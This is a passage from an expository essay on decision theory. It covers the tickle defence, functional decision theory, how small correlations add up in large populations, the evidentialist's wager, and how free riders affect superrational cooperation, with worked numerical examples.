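Information about oneself can also remove a correlation. Philosophers worked this out while defending EDT against a medical example. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) presents a version with numbers. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Of people with the gene, 80% get cancer, compared with 20% of those without it. An agent therefore has a 65% chance of cancer if she smokes and a 26% chance if she doesn't. If smoking is worth 5 units to her and cancer is worth −100, EDT appears to value smoking at −60 and abstaining at −26. Yet abstaining can't change her genes, and almost everyone agrees that she should smoke.

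The "tickle defence" is the argument that EDT does not really recommend abstaining. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, so an agent who feels the urge already has evidence that she has the gene. Suppose the urge puts her chance of having it at 75%. That chance is the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −60 and abstaining −65. Her knowledge of the urge "screens off" the gene from the act, which means that once she has taken the urge into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the gene.

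The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the argument to all rational agents. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows these beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause.

This may remove some of the correlation that superrational cooperation depends on. Suppose a brother and sister were both raised to be generous. When the sister reads the letter, she feels a strong pull towards C. That feeling is evidence that her brother will send C, and she can take account of it before she decides. In the Beta model, she has then already counted herself in the tally, so she can't count herself again when she posts the card.

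But the siblings may also reason from motives to decisions in similar ways. She may know exactly how generous she feels and how much she wants the money, and still not know whether her reasoning will lead her to C or D. If her brother reasons similarly, her conclusion is evidence about his. Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) endorses the tickle defence for the smoking case. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed admits are versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

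Oesterheld adds that the smokers in such a study did not decide by reading the study and applying EDT to it. A person who abstains on those grounds is not doing what the non-smokers in the sample did, so her abstaining is poor evidence that she lacks the gene. By contrast, a superrational player who sends C is doing what she hopes the other superrational players are doing.

How much correlation the tickle defence removes depends on how well people know themselves. Schwarz doubts that a rational agent must know her own desires, since EDT only requires her to choose the act that is best given the beliefs and desires she actually has. Someone who has never been sure how generous she is can learn this from what she does, so her choice is still evidence about her brother's temperament.

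Richard Jeffrey tried to extend the defence to the end of deliberation, when the agent's beliefs reflect everything she has thought through. Schwarz objects to a similar move in Ahmed's book. If the agent is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and the value of abstaining is undefined. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news. Skyrms showed that deliberation as Eells and Jeffrey conceived it does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger drops one of their assumptions and finds that the two theories then conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choice. Agreement would be bad for superrationality, because an evidentialist who comes to agree with CDT in a prisoner's dilemma will defect.

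### Agents who share part of one's procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a rival to both EDT and CDT, separates the correlations that should count from those that shouldn't. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and think an agent should ask which output would have the best results. When the agent imagines a different output, she imagines everything that depends on it changing too, and holds the rest of the world fixed. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

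A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates with her copy because their decisions, like the answers of two identical calculators, come from the same algorithm. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a player who controls her algorithm's output therefore also controls her twin's. She still smokes in the problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, because the gene is more like a calculator's pink colour, which its calculations don't affect.

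Partial likeness is harder to handle. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". Topper applies this to two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, meaning that the other agent makes the same choice with probability 0.8. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 for cooperating and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of a match exceeds 75%.

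An evidentialist would do the same calculation, but a follower of FDT has to leave out of the 0.8 any agreement that doesn't come from a shared procedure. Topper says the biggest open problem in FDT is the lack of any method for telling from raw data whether agreement has this source.

One way to interpret partial similarity is to reuse the copy model, with Δ as the probability that two fully specified procedures logically must give the same output. But a complete description of two human brains might show that they never compute the same function, in which case even close friends would have no correlation in this sense.

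MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign marks negative numbers there too, the calculator computes something different from ours, but if it marks positive numbers, the calculator does the same sums in another notation. MacAskill sees nothing in the calculator's physical workings that settles which it is doing, and he thinks "similar algorithm" has the same problem as "same algorithm". One can reply that the calculators match perfectly once the symbols are translated, and that FDT needs only such a match. But MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation a great many physical processes can be matched in this way, perhaps including parts of the US economy.

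He also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run or represent the player's algorithm, so on the natural reading FDT treats the link between prediction and choice as merely statistical. If so, when strangers make the same choice because they share a culture, their agreement would give a follower of FDT no reason to cooperate, however reliable it was.

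Functional decision theory (FDT) also lacks an account of what follows from an impossible supposition, so for now it gives a clear answer for copies but not for most strangers. If an agent's function outputs D, supposing that it outputs C is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that mathematicians do reason from false suppositions, but they do so to derive contradictions, from which anything follows. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, likewise observes that FDT requires a theory of impossible suppositions, which its proponents admit they lack.

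### Whether Δ has a right value

EDT has a milder form of the same problem. A player can test only one of the two probabilities that make up Δ. If she defects, she may learn how often others cooperate when she defects, but not what they would have done had she cooperated.

Some writers on superrational cooperation conclude that correlations between decisions are subjective in a way that ordinary predictions are not. Suppose Alice always defects and has learned, correctly, that agents like Bob then cooperate 5% of the time. She might think that they would cooperate 10% of the time if she cooperated, or 90%. If cooperating means giving a gift worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver, she should defect on the 10% estimate and cooperate on the 90% estimate. But if she believes the 10% estimate, she will keep defecting, so she will never find out if it is wrong. Bob may hold the 90%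 estimate about her, and the two could agree about every fact that either can check and still fail to cooperate.

Cooperating at random now and then, to see what happens, would not help much. A coin toss doesn't depend on the reasons she and Bob share, so a choice based on it gives no evidence of what those reasons will lead him to choose.

Oesterheld is more optimistic. He agrees that nobody can state general principles for how decisions correlate, and compares the difficulty to identifying the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics. But he expects a correct theory of inductive reasoning and a correct decision theory to determine the correlations together, though the answer would probably depend on one's prior beliefs. Good reasoners might also converge without such a theory, because the habits of thought that predict checkable facts well could be much the same everywhere.

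The worry is weakest for near-copies, because anyone can run one program on two machines and see that the outputs agree, and that experience carries over to untested cases. The worry is much stronger for a stranger who shares some of one's reasoning, where Δ is small and errors in it matter most.

### Agents who do the opposite

A negative Δ would give a player a further reason to defect, but Oesterheld finds it implausible in general. A person might think that about 0.1% of the agents who have considered superrational cooperation with distant strangers practise it. If she learned that one such agent, picked at random, does practise it, she would raise her estimate slightly. The Beta model also never gives a negative Δ. Some eccentric agents may reason as she does and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld sees no reason why evolution would make them common.

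There is also a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so three agents cannot all be opposites of one another. To get the general result, score each of n agents 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The variance of the total score is the sum of the n individual variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. A variance can't be negative, so the covariances cannot add up to less than minus the sum of the individual variances. Each individual variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The covariances therefore add up to at least −n/4, and dividing by the number of pairs gives

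average covariance ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

For twenty players, the limit is −1/76. They would reach it if exactly ten of them always cooperated and nobody could tell in advance which ten. A player who cooperates then expects nine of the other nineteen to do so, and one who defects expects ten. Δ is −1/19, and cooperating costs her an expected $2 in gifts on top of the $5 she gives up. If the players were copies, cooperating would instead bring her $38. (Had the postal worker announced how many of all twenty would cooperate, herself included, he would have created a negative correlation of just this kind.)

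The limit applies to the average pair, not to every pair. Nineteen copies and one contrarian who always does the opposite have a high average covariance, because 171 of the 190 pairs agree perfectly. But the contrarian's Δ is −1 with everyone else. He gets nothing if he sends C and $43 if he sends D. A player needs some reason to believe she isn't the contrarian, and the limit doesn't provide one. Nor does it show that the average correlation is above zero, since a population of unrelated agents also satisfies it.

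Oesterheld suggests that a player who is unsure whether the correlations are positive or negative should act as if they are mostly positive, because she has more at stake if they are. Suppose she thinks Δ is equally likely to be −1/19 or 0.4. Cooperating costs her $2 in expected gifts in the first case and brings her $15.20 in the second. The average gain is $6.60, which is more than the $5 she could keep by defecting. If the second value were only +1/19, the expected loss and gain would cancel out and she should defect. Oesterheld accepts that the argument depends on how likely the player thinks each value is, and is not certain that it works at all.

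## How a small correlation adds up over a large population

A Δ of one in a million doesn't justify cooperating with a single stranger, since hardly any gift is worth a million times what the giver gives up. It might be enough if one act of cooperation could reach a very large number of agents who could each benefit the cooperator. Oesterheld relies on populations of this size to defend cooperation among agents who are mostly not copies of one another.

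### Ten million more cooperators

Oesterheld's argument has four premises:

1. The total number of agents is vast.
2. Perhaps 99.99% of them do not correlate with her at all in this decision.
3. The remaining 0.01% still come to a billion agents.
4. If she cooperates, each of that billion becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate.

She should therefore expect 10 million more cooperators if she cooperates than if she defects. The other 99.99% may benefit from her generosity and give nothing back, but they would behave the same way if she defected, so they don't affect the comparison.

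If a billion agents are 0.01% of the population, the population is ten trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. With the same proportions, Earth's eight billion people would include 800,000 correlated agents, and her cooperation would be evidence of 8,000 more cooperators. Few people ever get to help 800,000 others with one decision. Oesterheld thinks that on Earth the ordinary effects of our actions may well matter more than what they indicate about how others will act.

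Oesterheld looks for the larger population in cosmology. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in 2003 that a spatially infinite universe was the simplest and most popular model, and some other theories also imply a great many civilisations that can never interact. Oesterheld called superrational cooperation with their inhabitants multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Each agent can still look after things in its own region that distant agents care about. For example, someone who wants less suffering anywhere gains, by her own standards, when a civilisation she will never hear of treats its animals better.

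She doesn't have to be sure that the universe is large. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and there are no correlated agents if it is small, she still expects 5 million more cooperators. Oesterheld notes, however, that someone who cares about the average welfare in the universe has a reason to act as if it were small, because she could then affect that average more.

The 1% figure is the least secure part of the argument because nobody has a way to measure it. The conclusion can still hold if the figure is much too high, since a Δ of 0.001% would still give 10,000 more cooperators. But if Δ is exactly zero, there would be no additional cooperators, however large the population.

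### The threshold with many players

The rule for two players extends easily to many. Suppose that every cooperator gives b to each of the other players, that m of the others correlate with her, and that Δ is the same for all m. Write U for what she expects to receive from the uncorrelated players, which is the same whatever she does. Then

- cooperating has an expected value of m × P(C | C) × b + U;
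- defecting has an expected value of m × P(C | D) × b + U + c.

Cooperation pays when

mΔb > c.

If the correlated players have different values of Δ, she can replace mΔ with the sum of those values. One exact copy counts for as much as a hundred agents with a Δ of 0.01 each.

In the game with twenty players, b is $2 and c is $5, so mΔ has to exceed 2.5:

| Other players who correlate with her | Δ must exceed | Equivalent chance of a match |
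|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.25 | impossible |

If only two other players are correlated with her, she should defect even if both are exact copies of her. If all nineteen are correlated with her, she should cooperate when each has little more than an even chance of matching her choice. With a billion correlated players, the required Δ would be 2.5 in a billion.

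Having more players lowers the Δ she needs only because she pays her $5 once, however many players receive the $2. In Hofstadter's original game, each player is in nineteen pairings, and sending C costs her something in every one. The cost therefore grows as fast as the benefit, and she needs the same Δ against nineteen similar players as against one. Having more players also helps less if the recipients have to divide a fixed benefit among themselves.

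A player who multiplies a tiny Δ by a billion might worry that its true value is slightly below zero. The mathematical limit on negative correlation partly protects her. If every pair of players has the same Δ, cooperating can lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, whether there are twenty players or a trillion, while the possible increase grows with the population.

### How likely the gain is

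Ten million is an expected value, and very different prospects can have the same expected value, so it matters what exactly she is uncertain about. Three models show how much it matters. In all three, Δ is 1% for each of a billion agents.

Suppose first that each of the billion agents independently has a 1% chance of being her copy and otherwise decides on unrelated grounds. The number of copies then has a mean of 10 million and a standard deviation of √(10⁹ × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3,000. She can be practically certain that it lies between 9.98 and 10.02 million. Every copy will make the same choice she does, whether she cooperates or defects. She has no idea which agents are copies, but this creates little uncertainty about how many there are.

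In the Beta model, she is instead unsure how common cooperation is, and her own choice is one piece of data about it. If α and β are both 49.5, she expects half of the others to cooperate, and Δ is 1/100. She should expect 495 million cooperators if she defects and 505 million if she cooperates. But her uncertainty about the cooperation rate is still about five percentage points, so the actual number could easily be 50 million above or below either figure. The probability that a majority cooperates is about 54% if she cooperates and 46% if she defects. Someone who saw the final count could learn very little about which she had chosen.

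In this model, choosing to cooperate makes her slightly more optimistic about agents in general, but no particular 10 million agents follow her lead. For any number, the chance that at least that many agents cooperate is higher if she cooperates.

In the Beta model, an agent's choice can remain important evidence in a large population even after she has seen many other choices. If she saw the choices of a million other agents from the same pool, Δ would fall to about one in a million, which is far too low to justify cooperating in a twenty-player game. But among a billion agents whose choices she hadn't seen, she would still expect about 1,000 more cooperators if she cooperated than if she defected. When she has seen many choices, this difference is roughly the number of agents she hasn't observed divided by the number she has.

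In the last model, there is a 1% chance that the whole billion will do as she does and a 99% chance that none of them has any connection with her. She might see things this way if she were unsure of some general claim, such as whether the same argument can link the decisions of strangers at all. The expected gain is again 10 million cooperators, but she will almost certainly give up c and get nothing for it.

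The condition mΔb > c is the same in all three models, because expected values add up in the same way whether or not the terms are independent. A player who cares only about the expected total should therefore make the same choice in all three. A risk-averse player could reasonably cooperate in the model with independent copies and defect in the all-or-nothing model.

Real uncertainty is likely to contain something of both, and it takes very little of the second kind to spoil the near-certainty of the first. Let ρ be the correlation between one agent's being her copy and another's being her copy. The variance of the number of copies is then

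m × 0.01 × 0.99 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a billion agents and a ρ of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the gain rises from about 3,000 to about 10 million, which is as large as the expected gain. An agent's chance of gaining anything therefore depends mainly on how confident she is in claims that apply to everyone at once. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that strangers' decisions are ever linked in this way, and that if they are, 2% of the billion are copies of her. She then has an even chance of gaining 20 million more cooperators or none.

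### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number is a notorious way to reach absurd conclusions. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a mugger promises to produce an astronomical amount of good if his victim hands over her wallet. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But if she maximises expected value and gives his claim any probability above zero, she will hand over the wallet if he promises enough. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, uses the case to illustrate what philosophers call fanaticism, letting very improbable, very high payoffs dominate one's decisions.

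Oesterheld replies that superrational cooperation in a large universe usually differs from Pascal's mugging, in which the victim has one tiny chance of an enormous prize. The superrational player has an enormous number of small chances, and many of them will succeed. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is very unlikely to be blue, but we can be confident that the box contains many blue balls (about 1,000, give or take 32).

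This is correct for independent copies. It also shows that a policy of ignoring small probabilities, which some philosophers recommend as a defence against Pascal's mugging, has to apply to the combined probability. If she dismissed each agent separately because it was probably not her copy, she would ignore 10 million copies that almost certainly existed.

Oesterheld's stated condition is that the other agents' decisions are "mostly independent of one another", but agents who all correlate with her must also correlate a little with each other. If their decisions were completely independent, and everyone was equally likely to cooperate, she could have a Δ of 0.01 with at most 1/0.01², or 10,000, of them. The reply instead requires their decisions to be nearly independent given her own choice. Independent copies meet this condition because they are correlated with each other only through all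 doing what she does.

The Beta model does not meet this condition, because the agents' choices all depend on the same unknown rate of cooperation. She therefore can't be confident of a good result, but she isn't betting on a remote possibility either. She is like someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast chance of rain has risen from 46% to 54%.

Oesterheld's reply fails for the all-or-nothing model, where there is only one chance and it succeeds either for everybody or for nobody. But 1% is a much better chance than the mugger offers, and people routinely insure their houses against less likely disasters. The comparison with the mugger would be fair if the chance were one in a trillion and the population correspondingly larger.

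Some philosophers would tell her to cooperate even then. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that refusing all such long shots has worse implications than accepting them. Someone who refuses must turn down trade-offs that each look attractive, and her rankings must depend on remote events she can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems, but many people will find them easier to accept than the long shots.

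### The evidentialist's wager

All of this assumes that evidence about other agents is a reason to act, which followers of CDT deny. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that large numbers should often move even someone who thinks CDT is probably right. (Oesterheld is one of the co-authors.)

Their main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A always contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or nothing, depending on the prediction. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking B alone saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking B alone.

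Someone who gives EDT a 1% chance of being right, and weights each theory's stakes by its probability, should take both boxes. The weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives under EDT and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives under CDT, so the stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as large to change her mind. Suppose she is an altruist, and m agents elsewhere, whose saved lives she also cares about, face similar boxes. Each is one percentage point more likely to take B alone if she does. These agents multiply the stakes under EDT by 1 + 0.01m but don't change the stakes under CDT, because she has no causal effect on what they do. At m = 1,025 the factor reaches 11.25. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, given one estimate that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

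The same method gives a simple result for the donation game. Let e be her probability that EDT is correct. Cooperating is better by mΔb − c according to EDT and worse by c according to CDT. Weighting these by e and 1 − e, she should cooperate when

e × mΔb > c.

Doubt about EDT therefore works like a reduction in Δ. Against nineteen exact copies, a player should cooperate if she gives EDT a probability above 5/38, or about 13%. If she expects 10 million more players to cooperate if she does than if she doesn't, a probability of 1% is enough as long as each cooperator's gift is worth more to her than 1/100,000 of what she gives up.

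The calculation assumes that a person should hedge between decision theories, and the paper defends this assumption with several examples. In one, box A is known to be empty, so CDT is indifferent between taking B alone and taking both, while EDT strongly favours taking B alone. Someone 90% sure of CDT has nothing to lose by taking B alone, so it would be odd to say she has no reason to. In another, a book from the distant future settles which theory is right, and she can read it for $5 before choosing between the boxes of medicine. Refusing to pay seems reckless with so many lives at stake, but a person who simply follows one theory would refuse, because she would be spending $5 and then doing what she was going to do anyway.

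MacAskill and colleagues admit that hedging between decision theories has a problem they cannot solve. If an agent should be unsure which theory is right, she should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on indefinitely. A rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one finds most probable and ignore the others. Someone who adopts this rule and favours CDT will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect in the donation game, however many correlated agents there are.

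Correlated agents can also make CDT the higher-stakes theory, so the method doesn't always favor EDT. In this it differs from a well-known way of comparing total and average utilitarianism, which gives total utilitarianism the higher stakes whenever there is more than one person. The paper's example is an evil twin. An agent raising money for charity can take an opaque box alone, or take both the box and a certain $10,000. The box probably contains $20,000 if she leaves the $10,000 behind. Her twin always chooses as she does, but he is offered half the amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin cuts the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while those under CDT stay at $10,000.

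With more agents, the balance between helpful and harmful correlations becomes important. MacAskill and colleagues say that it would be a striking coincidence if agents who tend to choose alike exactly balanced those who tend to choose oppositely, and that any imbalance in a large population makes the stakes under EDT high. But for an agent who has no idea which way the balance tips, the possible gain and loss cancel in expectation, however unlikely it is that the true numbers are equal. She needs some reason to think that agents who choose as she does are more common. MacAskill and colleagues argue by induction that, without evidence that she is unusual, she should expect others to resemble her more often than they do the reverse.

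The wager also makes cooperation a long shot for a player who doubts EDT. If EDT is wrong, her evidence about a billion agents gives her no reason to cooperate, and the agents can't be wrong about this independently of one another. A player who gives EDT a 1% chance is therefore in much the same position as one who accepts the all-or-nothing model, even if she thinks the copies themselves are scattered independently. Oesterheld's box of balls reassures someone who is fairly confident in EDT, but not someone who finds EDT almost incredible and cooperates only because the population is so large.

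Baker makes the corresponding objection to the rule of choosing between moral theories by weighting the stakes under each theory by one's probability that it is true. He argues that a theory with high enough stakes can determine the result even if one considers it very improbable. He also doubts that the usual remedies work. One remedy is to limit how much one cares about anything, but some of the theories one is unsure about allow no such limit. The wager also weights stakes by probability, so it is most persuasive for people who already take EDT seriously. Acting on it is ordinary hedging for someone who gives EDT a probability of 20% or 30%, but at one in a billion it is the same as doing what the mugger asks, because a tiny probability of enormous stakes decides the choice.

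### A large election

Decision theorists have looked for realistic cases in which large numbers make EDT and CDT disagree. Oesterheld says they often mention large elections, and cites Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so voting only to affect the result seems a waste of time. But a person's decision to vote may be evidence that others on her side will vote too. Leslie suggested that people half accept this when they ask themselves, "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?"

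Suppose two parties have a million supporters each, and a supporter of one party expects half of each side to turn out. She can predict each side's turnout only to within about two percentage points, and learning about one side doesn't help her predict the other. If she treats herself as a typical supporter, the Beta model gives a Δ of 0.0016. She can therefore expect about 1,600 more votes from her party's other supporters if she votes than if she abstains.

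The uncertainty in the margin between the parties is about 28,000 votes. In an even race, one extra vote raises her party's chance of winning by about 1 in 70,000, and 1,601 extra votes raise it by about 2.3 percentage points. If she would pay $1,000 for her party to win, her vote is worth about 1.4 cents to her under CDT and over $22 under EDT. If voting takes $5 worth of her time, she should vote if she follows EDT but stay at home if she follows CDT.

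The result depends heavily on the assumption that her vote is no evidence about turnout for the other party. Supporters of both parties have the same weather, the same holiday and much the same civic education. If she learns from her own vote that people in general are keener to vote than she had thought, she should expect 1,600 more votes for the other side as well. The two effects cancel, leaving only her own vote, worth 1.4 cents. Her vote is evidence of a net gain for her party only if her reason for voting is specific to its supporters.

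Her motive matters too. If she votes only because of this calculation, her vote is evidence about other supporters who do such calculations, and there can't be many of them. If there are a hundred, and each is ten percentage points more likely to vote if she does, she should expect ten more votes, which together with her own are worth about 16 cents to her. An election therefore shows how evidence could add up over a million people, but the evidence probably doesn't add up to much for the few voters who reason this way.

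### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite and matter takes every physically possible arrangement somewhere, infinitely many agents correlate with any given player. This makes m infinite in mΔb > c, and the arithmetic stops working. Infinitely many others will cooperate whether she cooperates or defects, because infinitely many cooperators are uncorrelated with her. Both totals are infinite, so ordinary arithmetic can't give a difference between them.

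Everyone who cares about total value in an infinite universe has a version of this problem, including followers of CDT. If the universe already contains infinite value, saving a life doesn't increase the total. Most proposed solutions compare two outcomes place by place. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, set out a principle of this kind that nearly all the proposals support. For each place and each amount of value that might exist there, one multiplies the amount by the change a choice makes to its probability. If these products add up to more than zero in any order, the choice is an improvement.

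A CDT agent can usually apply this principle easily, because her actions have foreseeable effects on only a finite part of the universe. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that the principle is harder to apply under EDT, because an agent's choice is also evidence about her doubles in infinitely many distant places.

Suppose each distant cooperator makes its own region better by b, by the player's standards, and would otherwise leave it at zero. If she is the only one who gives up c, the sum contains infinitely many terms of Δb and one loss of c. It is infinite in any order, so she should cooperate however small Δ is. But an infinite universe also contains infinitely many exact copies of her, who share her aims and will each give up c if she does. The sum then has infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, and whether it comes out positive or negative depends on the order in which they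 are added. In that case the principle does not determine what she should do, and her two options may be incomparable.

Fixing the order in which agents are counted can give an answer. MacAskill and colleagues use a rule called Expected Catching Up, which the philosopher Frank Arntzenius adapted from earlier work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this rule, one act is better than another if it has the higher expected value inside every sphere around the agent above a certain size. If a player has no copies, and b = 2, c = 5 and Δ = 0.01, cooperating has the higher expected value in every sphere with more than 250 correlated agents. If she has copies who also lose c by cooperating, the result depends on the ratio of correlated agents to copies in large spheres, rather than on the number of correlated agents as in the finite case.

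Under Expected Catching Up, the verdict can depend on where people are located. Infinitely many people lose from her cooperation and infinitely many gain. The same people can therefore always be rearranged, with those who lose mostly near her and those who gain mostly far away, so that the losses are larger in every big sphere. This reverses the rule's verdict, though every person is exactly as well off as before. The rule thus conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which two worlds with the same people at the same welfare levels are equally good. But Amanda Askell has shown that the Pareto principle, together with some other plausible assumptions, makes a great many infinite worlds incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably have to accept a view that supports their wager.

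On such a view, the stakes under EDT keep growing as the sphere grows, while those under CDT stay finite, so any probability of EDT above zero favors acting on EDT. Even a person who is 99.9999% sure of CDT should do so. Those who worry about fanaticism will see this as a reason to distrust the method, especially since other improbable theories can also involve infinite stakes and may imply the opposite choice.

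Oesterheld is unsure whether superrationality makes infinite ethics harder or is a step towards solving it. He expects a solution to preserve most of the conclusions drawn from finite cases. If he is right, an infinite population supports cooperation for the same reason a very large one does, but the player can no longer assume there are enough correlated agents to outweigh any sacrifice. She has to ask what share of the agents who decide as she does would help her, and what share would make a sacrifice alongside her.

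## When help goes to agents who give nothing back

In Oesterheld's illustrative figures, 9,999 of every 10,000 agents don't correlate with a cooperator at all. If the cooperator helps others indiscriminately, nearly all of her help will go to these uncorrelated agents. A few of them may be generous for their own reasons. The rest are free riders, who benefit from cooperation without cooperating.

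The unfairness of helping free riders doesn't matter to a player who cares only about her own payoff, since she gives up c whether a cooperator or a free rider gets her gift. A better objection is that the other cooperators decide as she does, so if her gifts go mostly to free riders, theirs do too. She then gives up c in full and gets back only the tiny part of their help that reaches her.

Oesterheld replies that it "does not matter" if cooperators also benefit many free riders. He is right only about kinds of help that can be given to one agent without leaving less for the rest.

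### A benefit that reaches everyone

In the game with twenty players, a cooperator adds $2 to every other player's payoff. Suppose ten of the other nineteen correlate with her, each with a Δ of 0.5. Her cooperation is then evidence of 10 × 0.5 × $2 = $10 more in expected payoff from those ten, twice the $5 she could keep. Suppose the organiser then adds a million people who always send D and who also get $2 from each cooperator. This costs the organiser another $2 million per cooperator but takes nothing from the original players, so she still has $10 to gain and $5 to lose by cooperating.

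The condition for cooperating is still mΔb > c, which doesn't depend on the number of free riders. Economists call a good "non-rival" when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. A mathematical proof is non-rival, because a million idle readers don't stop a diligent one from using it. When help is non-rival, free riders don't make a cooperator worse off, so any effort to exclude them would be wasted.

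### A benefit that has to be divided

Food, money and working hours run out. Suppose each cooperator has a fixed benefit B to give and splits it evenly among the N other agents. Write f for the share of those agents who correlate with her, so that m = fN. If she cooperates, she expects fNΔ more cooperators than if she defects, and each of them gives her B/N. Multiplying these, she should cooperate when

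fΔB > c.

The size of the population has cancelled out. A larger population contains more correlated agents, but each of them has to split the same B among more recipients. With an f of 0.0001 and a Δ of 0.01, she gains a millionth of B in any population:

| Other agents | Correlated agents | Extra cooperators if she cooperates | What each gives her | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 | B / 1 million | B / 1 million |
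| 8 billion | 800,000 | 8,000 | B / 8 billion | B / 1 million |
| 10 trillion | 1 billion | 10 million | B / 10 trillion | B / 1 million |

B must therefore exceed a million times c. She would face the same threshold in a game with a single agent picked at random, so the vast population does not help her. The last row does have ten million extra cooperators, but each gives her only a ten-trillionth of what it hands out. Oesterheld's reply fails here. If the free riders disappeared, her gain would be 10,000 times as large.

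A large population can't make the evidentialist's wager work in this case either. A player who gives EDT a 1% chance of being right needs B to exceed 100 million times c, however many agents there are.

CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* argues that even fellow cooperators devote only a proportionate share of their attention and resources to any one agent's priorities, and that this share shrinks as more kinds of participant join. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality.) CLR concludes that the huge number of agents involved is not enough by itself to justify cooperating. The gains come from agents helping one another where this takes few of their resources, as in ordinary trade.

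### Help that can be aimed

A cooperator may know something about who is likely to be a free rider. Let π be the share of each cooperator's help that reaches correlated agents. (It has nothing to do with circles.) The m correlated agents then divide πB from each cooperator, so each of them gets about πB/m. Since she expects mΔ more cooperators if she cooperates, she should do so when

πΔB > c.

If cooperators give to everyone equally, π equals f and this is the condition for a divided benefit. If they aim perfectly, π is 1 and the condition is ΔB > c, the rule for two players. With a Δ of 0.01, the required benefit depends on aim as follows:

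| Share of help that reaches correlated agents (π) | B must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100c |
| 10% | 1,000c |
| 1% | 10,000c |
| 0.01% (no aim at all) | 1,000,000c |

Aiming her help well can make cooperation up to 10,000 times as rewarding. But even perfect aim leaves her with a threshold of 100c, because it doesn't strengthen the weak correlation.

Oesterheld illustrates the value of superrational cooperation with a calculation that assumes help reaches only superrational agents. There are n such agents, and their decisions correlate perfectly. Each can produce a benefit of b<sub>u</sub> for itself, or a benefit of b<sub>other</sub> for each of k superrational agents picked at random. If one agent chooses to help others, all n do. Each helper has a k/n chance of picking any given agent, so each agent expects to receive n × (k/n) × b<sub>other</sub> = k × b<sub>other</sub>. An agent should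 help others when this exceeds b<sub>u</sub>. Oesterheld infers that the number of defectors doesn't affect whether a superrational agent should cooperate.

In the notation used above, k × b<sub>other</sub> is B, b<sub>u</sub> is c, and both Δ and π are 1. Aim is perfect because the agents pick their k recipients from a list that contains no free riders. If they picked from the whole population, and only 0.01% of it was superrational, an agent would expect to gain a ten-thousandth as much. Suppose k is 1 and a gift is worth three times what it costs. With the clean list, she expects to gain 3 at a cost of 1. Without it, she expects to gain 0.0003 at the same cost, so the number of free riders makes giving a net loss.

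Oesterheld says that his example unrealistically assumes perfect symmetry. The example also assumes perfect aim, and relaxing that assumption can reverse the result even if the symmetry holds.

### Helping a set of values

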